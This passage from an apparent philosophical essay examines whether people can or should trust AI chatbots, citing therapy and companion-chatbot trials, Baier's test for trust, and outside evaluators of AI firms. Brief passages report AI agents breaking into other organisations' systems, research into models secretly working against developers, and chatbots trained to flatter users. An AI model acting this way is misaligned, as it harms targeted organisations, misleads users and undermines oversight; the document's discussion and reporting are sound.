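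Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 American adults who had marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, while anxiety scores fell by 2.3 and 0.1 points. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

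The comparison with a waiting list doesn't show how much the relationship contributed, because people on a waiting list get no exercises or attention, and they know it. Therabot gave its users techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which also help people who get them from a workbook. To find out whether trust made the difference, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by giving some participants the same exercises through a non-conversational program. Clinicians and researchers also read Therabot's messages after it sent them so they could step in if something went wrong, which means people were looking after the participants, even if the participants didn't think of the bond that way.

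On the standard alliance questionnaire, patients report whether they feel that the therapist likes and appreciates them. High scores suggest that many participants expected goodwill from the program, or answered as though they did. This is evidence that people give chatbots something close to agent-directed trust, but not that the goodwill exists, because the questionnaire only measures patients' impressions.

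*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies. AI had written the replies, but the researchers attributed some to a human. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had sent them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than ones that showed understanding.

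This is roughly what Løgstrup and Kirton would predict. An accurate description of someone's situation is useful whatever produced it, but "I'm so sorry" is worth little unless somebody is sorry. The label lowered the value of the replies but did not eliminate it. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The best explanation they found was that users felt heard. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, argue on similar grounds that simulated empathy could improve people's lives, partly because it lacks some of the biases in human empathy, though they acknowledge serious pitfalls.

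These results count against the crude claim that nobody could get anything of personal value from an exchange with something that doesn't care. They can't settle whether the relationship is counterfeit, because the critics never denied that it could be comforting.

### Effects on trust between people

Ryan also claims that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people. He might be worried that if people use the same word for what they feel towards a friend and towards a route planner, they could come to expect less of friends. That is possible, but people have long spoken of trusting ropes and brakes without any obvious harm to friendship.

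A more serious worry is that companion chatbots give people very little practice at tact and forgiveness. Baier thought that trust between people couldn't survive without both. The person who trusts has to overlook some failures, and the person trusted has to put up with some unfair criticism. A chatbot doesn't sulk or have headaches, and Marek can shout at it without apologising the next day. Someone who got most of his company this way might lose patience with friends, who ask more of him.

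Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the social effects of chatbot use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants who trusted it more also tended to become more dependent.

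The researchers assigned the voices and topics at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Similarly, people who were already growing dependent on the chatbot may have come to trust it more as a result. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how four weeks of chatbot use affected people overall.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatting with a companion chatbot to playing word games. Its 183 participants did one or the other for ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to participants' social health or relationships. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends, and people who most wanted company tended to see it that way.

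Ten minutes a day is light use, and three weeks is a short time for a friendship to end. Neither trial was designed to measure whether people trusted one another less, so the fear that chatbots will erode trust between people is mostly untested. The trials give some reason to worry about people who are already lonely, but little reason to expect harm to everyone else.

### Whether the AI trusts its users

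If close relationships need trust on both sides, it matters whether an AI system can trust anyone. Developers have begun to write about this. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to treat a user, by default, roughly as it would a member of the public whom it trusts to a fair degree but not unconditionally. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will be able to trust the company when it counts, but acknowledges that it sometimes tests the model in artificial situations. OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on authority, ranking instructions from OpenAI above those from developers, and those from developers above those from users.

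A chatbot that accepts a user's statement that she is a nurse, and answers accordingly, gives her the benefit of the doubt, which is at least reliance. For this to be trust in Baier's sense, the chatbot would need to care about something she could damage, and nobody has established that any chatbot does. The constitution's hopes about trust may matter if future systems have interests of their own, but they don't mean that Marek's companion has entrusted anything to him.

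### Believing nothing it says about itself

Suppose Marek believes nothing the chatbot says about itself. When it writes that it has been looking forward to their talk, he reads this as he would a line in a play. He still values the conversations, because putting his day into words for something that answers helps him see what he feels.

If this description is coherent, an interaction can matter a great deal to someone even if it involves no agent-directed trust. People had such interactions long before AI. A widow, for example, may talk at her husband's grave every Sunday without expecting anything from the gravestone. Unlike her, Marek gets answers, and he can value them as answers without supposing that anyone means them.

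He probably does need some unquestioning trust, because he couldn't talk freely if he kept wondering whether the next reply would mock his wife. He can stop wondering because that has never happened in two years. Whether he has a relationship with the chatbot is harder to say. He doesn't have a friendship, if friends must matter to each other, and he is clear-headed enough not to claim one. That also answers the charge of counterfeiting, since he isn't cheated by enjoying something he knows is an imitation.

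Marek may be wrong about himself. Kirton's couples also said sincerely that they expected nothing. If an update erased his wife's name from the chatbot's memory and he was more upset than he could explain, he might only want the old conversations back, as he would if he had lost a diary. But if he wanted the chatbot to be sorry, he had probably been trusting it.

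## Whether trust belongs with developers and auditors

When the company behind Replika changed its chatbots, some users were angry with the company as well as hurt by their companions. The company could at least do something about the anger, such as apologise or change the app back. More generally, several philosophers who think nobody should trust a chatbot propose that people rely on AI systems but trust only those who build, use and inspect them.

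### Keeping blame where it works

Al defends the proposal with the same point about responsiveness that he uses against trusting machines. Suppose a hospital buys a program that misses a tumour. Blaming the program won't improve its next scan, but if the patient's family blames the hospital, its managers may test the next program before they buy it, and the developer may fix this one to keep the hospital's business. So Al thinks people should trust developers and the institutions that use their products, because trust and blame can change how developers and institutions act.

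*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) summarises Joanna Bryson's argument that a system's complexity doesn't excuse its developer from answering for it. Institutions are complex too, but they often keep records of who did what and why. When a self-driving car crashes, people hold the company that built it to account, and Bryson would treat a company that makes only software the same way.

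Freiman warns that someone who trusts a machine as if it were a moral agent also treats it as responsible, so the people who designed, deployed or audited it face less scrutiny. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, add that developers could use this confusion to avoid accountability. After a missed tumour, for example, a hospital manager may find it convenient to blame the algorithm rather than the people who chose it or decided that no radiologist needed to look at the scan.

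Only experiments could show whether people who trust a machine blame its makers less. The effect might go the other way, because someone who trusted a product may be angrier with the company when it fails. Some Replika users who were attached to their AI companions still blamed the company.

### What a developer can answer for

A company can't promise much about behaviour it can't predict, and Duenser and Douglas point out that systems trained on data may be more likely than other software to behave unexpectedly. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that somebody had attacked its systems. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, OpenAI found four days after the announcement that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack.

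If the patient trusts a developer to make sure that its chatbot never invents a drug interaction, she is trusting it to do something no developer can yet do. But she could trust the developer to do less, such as test the chatbot, tell users about its faults and withdraw it if the faults are serious. Similarly, a dog's owner can't predict everything the dog will do, but she can keep it on a lead and admit it if the dog bites someone.

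Unpredictability therefore limits what people can trust a developer to do, but it doesn't rule out such trust. It also makes a developer's honesty only modest evidence that any particular answer is right.

### The rope and its maker

Some philosophers think trust in a technology is always trust in people. Freiman cites Joseph Pitt's slogan that "technology is humanity at work". On this view, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting the people who built and maintain it.

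Nguyen's climber with the old rope is a counterexample, because the maker's honesty has little bearing on whether the rope is still sound. She might admire the maker but distrust the rope, or have complete confidence in a new rope from a company she knows cheats its suppliers.

People can make the same distinction with software. Duenser and Douglas explain how someone can use a technology while distrusting the company behind it. She may dislike the company's values but have seen the product work, or she may trust the regulations it complies with. Or her employer may require her to use the product, in which case she need not trust anyone.

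However, the company that runs a chatbot can replace the underlying model overnight, whereas a manufacturer can't weaken a rope that the climber has already bought. A patient who has spent a year comparing the chatbot's answers with leaflets may then be using a model she has never tested. Her confidence in the chatbot should depend partly on whether she thinks the company would tell her about such a change.

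She therefore has to judge both the company and the chatbot's answers. Al's proposal concerns whom she can hold responsible, not how far she should question what the chatbot writes.

### Trusting strangers

Most people who use a chatbot couldn't name anyone who worked on it or audited it. But people often trust strangers. Baier gave the example of a plumber sent by the municipal drainage authority to clear her drains. She knows nothing about his contract and little about plumbing, but when she lets him into her basement, she takes for granted that he is skilled and bears her no ill will.

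Baier will soon find out whether her drains are clear, and she can complain to the authority if they aren't. But the patient may never learn that an answer was wrong, so she needs other evidence about the people she depends on. Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that if AI can be trustworthy at all, it is trustworthy in the way an institution is. On their account, it must be competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts of the situation, and there must be public evidence of both.

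Purves and colleagues apply this only to systems that help someone decide whether a person qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment, as when a bank considers a loan application. The patient's chatbot doesn't do that. Still, it seems reasonable to expect public evidence from any company that wants strangers to trust it.

Companies can often do without the trust of the people their systems affect. Amrute, Caplan and colleagues observe in *Trust Issues* that AI systems often have to prove useful only to the institutions that deploy them. An insurer might be happy with a program that settles claims cheaply, even if it wrongly rejects some of them. A customer whose claim is rejected hasn't decided to trust the program's developer and may never have heard of it, so she needs a way to appeal more than somebody to trust.

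Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong, whose argument Freiman discusses, conclude that people should ultimately trust only the democratic and political culture surrounding AI products. For the insurer's customer, this might mean trusting courts and journalists to make the insurer explain itself. An auditor could help them. The auditor would be another stranger whose work somebody has to check, but one careful audit can serve millions of people who couldn't do one themselves.

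### What each side relies on

Baier didn't think trust was always worth preserving. She imagined a husband who leaves the children's care to his wife and counts on her fear of hardship to keep her dutiful. The wife may count on hiding from him the ways she breaks his trust. It may be sensible for both of them to carry on, but Baier thought there was something "morally rotten" in such a relationship.

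Under the test she proposed, a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Fear, ignorance and gullibility usually fail the test. Love and professional pride usually pass. For example, a doctor who learns that her patients count on her pride in her work is likely to take more pride in it.

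Suppose a company's own tests show that its chatbot gets one drug question in 20 wrong, while most users believe it is wrong about one time in 1,000. The company keeps its figure private because users would rely on the chatbot less if they knew. The company is relying on their ignorance, so the relationship fails Baier's test even if nobody has yet come to harm. To repair it, the company would have to publish the figure where users will see it.

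Commercial motives don't always fail the test. People know that pharmacists make money from medicines, and few trust them less for it. A company that profits because people will pay for accurate answers can say so openly. But suppose a company finds that users come back more often when its chatbot agrees with them, and so trains the chatbot to agree. It then profits from users who mistake agreement for good judgement, as participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues did when they called a flattering chatbot "objective". Most users would probably value the chatbot's praise less if they knew why it was giving it.

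Some users might not mind being deceived or exploited. Baier admitted that people differ in how much they resent such treatment, and that "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust" might pass her test if people lacked ordinary pride. If a user knows that her chatbot flatters her to keep her subscribed and renews anyway, the relationship may pass the test but do her little good.

The test also applies to what users rely on in the company. If they count only on its fear of lawsuits, its managers have a reason to look for ways to cut corners without risking a lawsuit. Baier's 1991 Tanner Lectures described a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. Baier denied that this wife trusts him, because trust is an alternative to vigilance and threats.

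If fear of blame is all that keeps a company honest, its customers are only relying on it rather than trusting it. This is a problem for anyone who recommends trusting developers because blame can change their behaviour. Al could answer that blame also works by reminding decent people of what they owe others. Baier's view allows for this, since she thought trust could continue where fear was one motive among several.

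She herself worried that the test covers only two parties and is hard to apply to brief encounters. Both worries matter here because the patient may ask a single question through a pharmacy's app, which uses a model that another company built and a third organisation inspected. Even if each relationship in that chain passed the test, the patient might still be badly informed about the whole arrangement.

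### "Trustworthy AI" as advertising

Baier considered the words "Trust me!" a danger signal, because healthy trust rarely needs to be declared. Some critics were suspicious of the European guidelines for "trustworthy AI" for a similar reason. Metzinger called the story behind the phrase "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". He and Coeckelbergh both belonged to the expert group that drafted the guidelines, and they later wrote that the few ethicists among its 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

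They were accusing the group of ethics-washing, which Freiman explains as using the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, without any commitment to behaving ethically. One common tactic is to prolong ethical debate while the technology develops, so that strict rules arrive late or not at all.

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh saw the group at work, so their testimony carries some weight. But Metzinger also called the initiative the best platform then available anywhere for the next phase of discussion. Freiman notes that the European Union later based proposed legislation on the concept, so if anyone meant the phrase to keep regulation away from Europe, it doesn't seem to have worked for long.

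Calling an AI system "trustworthy" can unintentionally mislead people. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, argues that developers and users may mean different things by "trust". Developers may mean that the whole process behind a system is transparent and accurate. Users may take "trust" in a moral sense and adopt an unquestioning attitude, which Isaac thinks actively resists transparency. A company could therefore call its product trustworthy, be right in its own sense of the word, and leave its customers less inclined to look at the evidence.

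Ryan and Hatherley would like people to say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Freiman shares their concern about responsibility but doubts people will switch, because too many policymakers, investors and engineers already say "trustworthy AI". He thinks correcting them would waste effort that philosophers could spend on the people and institutions behind AI. They could, for example, draw attention to distrust, which can reveal shifts in power, and help communities that have had no say in how AI develops.

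Freiman is probably right that the phrase "trustworthy AI" will last. A company that calls its product "trustworthy" to avoid disclosing its error rate could also use "reliable" that way. But a customer who reads that a product is reliable may think to ask how often it fails, whereas "trustworthy" sounds like a remark about someone's character.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Outsiders had good reason to want more scrutiny of AI developers in 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during faulty tests, some dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic discovered the break-ins late or delayed disclosing them. An independent investigator can sometimes settle such questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the attack on Hugging Face and published its findings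 in August on the same day as OpenAI's report, so readers could compare the two.

In September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

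The signatories wrote that every company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A company can build trust without deserving it, so the phrase is open to the same suspicion as "trustworthy AI". But the signatories also made specific commitments, and on Hawley's account people need a commitment from someone before they can trust them to do something. The public can now complain if a company doesn't hire an auditor, even if no court will force it to hire one.

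By early December the companies had also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until those dates pass, the accord is mostly evidence of what the companies were willing to promise.

Some evaluators had started work by then. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and about the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing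 the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share everything with the public because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Baier allowed that some ignorance is proper, as when citizens trust security services to keep secrets. Withholding information from malicious actors fits that exception quite well, but commercial secrecy is harder to fit because it mainly protects the company. METR's right to dispute redactions helps because it lets the public know when the company is withholding something and whether an outsider who has seen the material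 agrees with that decision.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised in September.

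OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement protects the company from gossip, but it could also leave the most useful evidence unpublished, since an employee who knows that a manager ignored a warning may have nothing in writing.

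Both companies also choose who evaluates them. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But banks don't get to pick their inspectors. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who needs access to a company's models still has a reason not to offend it. A law that guaranteed access would help more than a promise from the company.

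Outside inspection could even make a company look less trustworthy. Duenser and Douglas note that when people follow a set of controls, others may credit the controls for their good behaviour. For many purposes this hardly matters. If an airline services its planes, passengers don't need to know whether it does so out of conscience or because it will be inspected.

The patient is in a worse position than the passengers, because the evaluators are mostly looking for risks other than medical errors. Apollo is studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic has written about the risk of chemical and biological weapons. These dangers are serious, and she benefits if competent people are watching for them. But she could trust both organisations completely and still not know how often her chatbot is wrong about medicines.

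## How much to trust, and on what grounds

The arguments that people can't do without trust mostly explain how it helps them. It saves them time, lets them speak freely and lets them believe things they could never check. These benefits don't show that a particular chatbot deserves trust. A patient in pain at night, with no pharmacist to call, would sleep better if she trusted her chatbot's answer about two medicines, even if the answer was made up.

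### When trust would be useful

Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, argues that the usefulness of trust is never one person's reason for trusting another to do something. She doesn't deny that trust is useful, or even that every shared project requires it. But on her view, trusting someone fully to do something involves believing that he will do it. People can believe something only for reasons they think bear on whether it is true, and the benefits of trusting him don't bear on whether he will do it.

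Her explanation is that when people find a reason convincing, they settle the question the reason is about. If the patient learns that her chatbot has answered thousands of similar questions correctly, she may conclude that its answer is probably right, and then she believes it. If she is convinced that trusting it would help her sleep, she has concluded only that trust would do her good. She may then wish she trusted it, or look for ways to make herself trust it, but she doesn't trust it yet.

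Holton had defended the opposite view with the trust circle, a drama-class exercise in which someone stands in the middle of a group, closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton thought she could be quite unsure that they would catch her and still decide to trust them. Hieronymi calls this entrusting, and thinks it falls short of full trust. Suppose two people have agreed to meet for dinner, and one learns that the other's friends are all celebrating that night at his favourite restaurant. She doubts he will keep their appointment but goes anyway. If she tells him this afterwards, he will probably be more bothered by her doubt than impressed by her decision to trust him.

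People can entrust their bodies or their money to someone they doubt, but Hieronymi argues that they can't do the same with their beliefs. If a friend accused of a serious mistake says she didn't make it, you can decide to act as though she is innocent. But she wants you to believe her, and you can't do that just by deciding that friends ought to trust one another. Similarly, the patient can decide to swallow the pill while she doubts the chatbot's answer, but she can't decide to believe that the pill is safe. Having nobody else to ask may be a good reason for her to take the risk, but it isn't a reason to think the chatbot is right.

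Hieronymi adds that the more someone has to rely on reasons of this kind, the less she trusts. A user who keeps telling herself that she has no choice but to trust her chatbot probably doesn't trust it much.

Hieronymi admits that her notion of trust is stricter than the ordinary one, by which we might say that the woman who fell backwards trusted the group. A more serious difficulty is that her argument is about belief, whereas unquestioning trust is a disposition. Nguyen's climbers practise falling so that they will stop questioning the rope, because worrying about it distracts them. The usefulness of trust is a good reason for this training, but only if the rope is sound, since a climber who learned to ignore a frayed rope would be in danger. Similarly, a patient saves time by not checking her chatbot's answers, but this is worthwhile only if the answers are usually right.

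Evidence that a source is reliable is a better reason to believe its answer, because it bears on whether the answer is true. But according to Hieronymi, it doesn't support full trust either. If you believe your friend only because you have calculated that she usually tells the truth, you are treating her like "a good thermometer", and if she is wrong you will feel disappointed rather than betrayed. To trust her, you need to think she is competent, means well and is responsible for what she tells you. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that trusting her also involves relying on her reasons for telling the truth, especially the fact that you are counting on her.

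The patient's best evidence about her chatbot is its track record, so on both Hieronymi's and Faulkner's accounts, she has no grounds for agent-directed trust in it.

### Whether trust can create trustworthiness

McGeer's *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008) defends trust that goes beyond the evidence. She argues that people's capacity to hope helps make their trust rational. When we trust someone with hope, we show them what they could be, which may encourage them to live up to it.

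Suppose a teenager would return the family car on time and undamaged seven times out of ten if his parents lectured him before lending it, and nine times out of ten if they showed confidence in him. Parents who show confidence have better grounds for it than parents who lecture, because their confidence makes him more reliable.

This is consistent with Hieronymi's view, because the parents' belief rests on how their son is likely to respond, which bears on whether he will bring the car back. But it partly closes the gap between needing to trust someone and having grounds to, since trusting someone can sometimes make them trustworthy. Parents can also misjudge when this will happen, as when they lend the car to a son who crashed it last week and didn't take it seriously. Carter (2022), in *Therapeutic trust*, therefore treats this kind of trust as an exercise of competence.

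Hopeful trust probably does not work on a chatbot. A patient who tells it that she is counting on it may change only the tone of its answer. McGeer's account seems to require that the trusted person can see himself as the other person sees him and want to deserve her good opinion. The teenager may still remember his parents' confidence when he is deciding whether to have a drink, but a chatbot with no memory of the patient's message will be unaffected by it the next day.

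Users can affect later models, however, because companies may train those models on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users often approve of conversations that may be bad for them, so training on their approval could lead people to trust a chatbot more even as it becomes less trustworthy.

Parents who lend a teenager the car in the hope that being trusted will make him more responsible usually check the car when it comes back. A user who trusts her chatbot's answers may never find out whether they were right, so her approval is weak evidence that they were accurate. Someone who looks up an answer, finds a mistake and reports it probably does more than she does to make the next model trustworthy.

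McGeer's argument applies more naturally to the people who build chatbots than to the chatbots themselves. An engineer who knows that patients are counting on her may insist on another round of tests. But a patient's hopes for the engineer are no reason to believe any particular answer the chatbot gives.

### Matching trust to accuracy

If people should trust a system only as far as it deserves, their trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how trustworthy the system is for the task. Peters and Visser find at least two versions of this idea in research on automation. Some researchers want a user's impression of how well a system performs to match its actual performance. Others want the user to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to. A user can have a very accurate impression of how well a system performs and still be bad at telling when to trust its recommendations.

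Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines and gets 80 right. A user who has heard this figure accepts 80 answers at random and rejects the other 20. About 16 of the answers she accepts will be wrong (20% of 80), and about 16 of those she rejects will be right (80% of 20). A more discerning user accepts exactly the 80 right answers. Both users accept the same number of answers, so that number alone doesn't show that the second user is better at deciding which answers to trust.

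The user who chooses at random would do better to give up matching. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer does K times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The expected harm from her policy is then 16K + 16. Accepting everything would bring the harm to 20K, because she would act on all 20 wrong answers, and rejecting everything would bring it to 80. Accepting everything is therefore least harmful when K is less than 4, and rejecting everything is when K is more than 4. Matching at random is never better than both, because its expected harm is a weighted average of theirs.

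This is an argument against accepting answers in proportion to the chatbot's accuracy, not against being 80% confident in each one. But even well-calibrated confidence may not be very useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

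To do better, a user needs a way to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 75 of the 100 questions concern common medicines, and the chatbot gets 72 of those right. The other 25 concern rare medicines, and it gets only eight right. A patient who knows this can accept the answers about common medicines and look up the rest. If her source is accurate, she will act on three wrong answers instead of 20. She needs to know which medicines are rare and where to look them up, but she doesn't need to understand pharmacology.

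In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine a more extreme case, in which a model is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than a coin toss. Then an explanation of how the model works reveals which cases it tends to get right. Users now have reason to trust it in those cases, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

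This also helps in judging the usual remedies for excessive trust. Peters and Visser list several, including showing users a system's past performance, examples of its failures and warnings about likely errors. A record of past performance can correct someone's overall impression of a system, but she can't use it to identify which answer to doubt. Warnings attached to particular answers can help her do that, which may be why ratings for each recommendation helped the physicians who worked with ChatGPT-5.1.

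### What trust should respond to

A user's trust could match a system's accuracy by luck. To rule this out, Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust by its cause.

They start from the idea that people always trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract might be to answer accurately, or to treat people of different races equally. A user trusts a system to keep a contract if she thinks it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to keep the contract, so that changing the ability would change her trust.

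For example, companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and more attractive interfaces, so a user who trusts a model because of its attractive interface may well be trusting a good model. But she would trust it just as much if somebody secretly made the model worse and left the interface unchanged. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails.

This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a chatbot, make it worse or better, and measure their trust again. For example, they could give two groups the same invented medical cases and the same chatbot, but lower its accuracy for one group without changing its manner. If both groups trusted it equally, their trust would depend on something other than accuracy. Technical knowledge may not prevent this, since one study that Jacovi and colleagues cite found that even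 data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

Such an experiment could misclassify some sensible people by grouping them with those who trust a chatbot for irrelevant reasons, such as the colour of its buttons. Suppose a patient trusts her chatbot because an auditor tested it in the spring, and the company makes it less accurate in the autumn. Her trust won't fall until the next audit, but it did depend on the chatbot's accuracy in the spring, because the auditor would have reported a bad result.

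Warranted trust can also be badly calibrated, though Jacovi and colleagues note that some researchers use "warranted" and "calibrated" interchangeably. For example, a user's confidence in a chatbot might rise and fall with its accuracy, which makes her trust warranted, but always be 15 percentage points too high.

Blame is a separate matter, since trusting an untrustworthy party can sometimes be justified, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If a company forged test results and a patient relied on them, the company should be blamed, and the patient shouldn't be told she should have been more careful.

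Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways that trust in a system can be warranted. Users may understand how it actually reached its answer and see that this fits what they already know about good reasoning, or the system may perform well in tests or in ordinary use.

The patient can't base much trust on understanding, because she doesn't know what good reasoning about drug interactions looks like. Even a program simple enough for her to read in full would give her little reason for confidence. Her chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. She might be reassured if it cited a reference book that she knows doctors use, just as patients can be reassured by a doctor who cites respected studies they couldn't follow. But she would need to check that the book exists and supports the answer.

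A chatbot's test performance is useful evidence for a patient only if the tests resemble her situation. An exam question about drug interactions might name both medicines correctly and give the patient's kidney function, whereas a real patient may misspell one of the names and forget to mention a herbal remedy. A chatbot could therefore pass the exam and still give her bad advice. Records of real conversations would be more realistic, but often nobody knows what the right answer would have been. An expert could weigh this evidence for her, but then she would have to trust the expert.

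### What users and developers should aim for

*Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, by Georg Starke and Marcello Ienca, takes a cautious approach to medical AI. It starts with cases in which trust or distrust has gone wrong, rather than with a definition of trust in medical AI. A patient who believes a chatbot because it is polite has made a mistake, and so has a doctor who ignores a good program because she dislikes computers. People who disagree about the nature of trust can often agree about such cases, but there is less agreement about what should replace these mistakes.

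*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) examines when users' trust in an assistant is justified, and distinguishes trust in its competence from trust in its alignment. Competence is the ability to do what users want, and alignment here means, roughly, acting in line with users' interests and values. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot is very accurate about drug interactions but always recommends the chain's own expensive painkiller. A patient could be justified in trusting its competence but not its alignment.

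Both are the kind of reason Hieronymi asks for, because they bear on whether the chatbot will do what the patient is counting on it to do. The patient doesn't have to imagine that it cares about her. It might serve her interests simply because its makers trained it to, and she could have good evidence that they did.

Such evidence is hard to get, though. Everything the pharmacy's chatbot writes might be true, so a test of its accuracy could miss the problem. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare the chatbot's recommendations with those of a source that doesn't sell painkillers, or find out how the company makes money from the chatbot. The patient is unlikely to do either while she is in pain.

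*Healthy distrust in AI systems* recommends distrust, at least for some uses of AI. For example, a health insurer might use a program to estimate a person's risk of many illnesses, then raise her premium or refuse to cover her based on the result. The paper argues that she may be justified in distrusting the program even if independent agencies have certified that it meets every requirement. The insurer makes more money if the program overestimates her risk, she can't see how it works, and perhaps no machine should make such decisions.

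The paper defines healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance towards a way of using AI in a particular setting. This distrust is partly rational and partly emotional, and may begin as just a feeling that something isn't right. The customer doesn't have to think that the program makes mistakes. According to the paper, her distrust may be justified even if the insurer doesn't overestimate anyone's risk.

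That last claim looks suspicious. The insurer's motive to inflate the program's estimates is a reason to investigate them, but if an investigation shows they are accurate, it is hard to see why the motive should still count. Jacovi and colleagues' notion of a contract helps here. The customer's distrust is unwarranted if she doubts that the program estimates her risk accurately, but warranted if she doubts that the insurer uses it in her interests. An accurate estimate can be the reason she loses her cover, so certifying the program as accurate doesn't answer this second complaint.

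The paper also borrows Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A sailor who chooses to cross an ocean full of pirates takes a risk, while a slave on the same ship is only in danger, because he didn't choose to go. Likewise, the insurer takes a risk when it adopts the program, but its customers didn't make that decision. Luhmann holds that trust applies to risk, not danger, so it makes no sense to expect the customers to trust the program. The patient with the chatbot is more like the sailor, because she can close the app.

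Psychologists have found that people in a distrustful state of mind do better in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail, but are also more likely to disbelieve correct information. The psychologist Ruth Mayo therefore suggests that people pause before accepting or rejecting a claim and concentrate on whether it is accurate. According to the paper, pausing helps mainly those who already know something about the subject, and people often ask a chatbot because they know little about it.

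Healthy distrust has a similar limit, because distrusting one thing requires trusting something else. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis relies on her experience of the disease. A computer scientist who knows no medicine might doubt the diagnosis because she notices a flaw in the scan that could have misled the program. The patient has neither kind of experience, although she may have read about chatbots that gave dangerous advice. Her distrust could lead her to check the leaflet, but it can't help her recognize a wrong answer just by reading it.

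Giacomo Zanotti's phrase "trustworthy, not trusted" suggests a third aim, to build systems that deserve trust without trying to get people to trust them. There is a good case for this, because a woman whose scan is read correctly benefits whether or not she trusts the program that helped read it. An organisation that tries to increase trust may also find it easier to improve the interface than the model, a shortcut it would have no reason to take if it worked only on accuracy and fairness.

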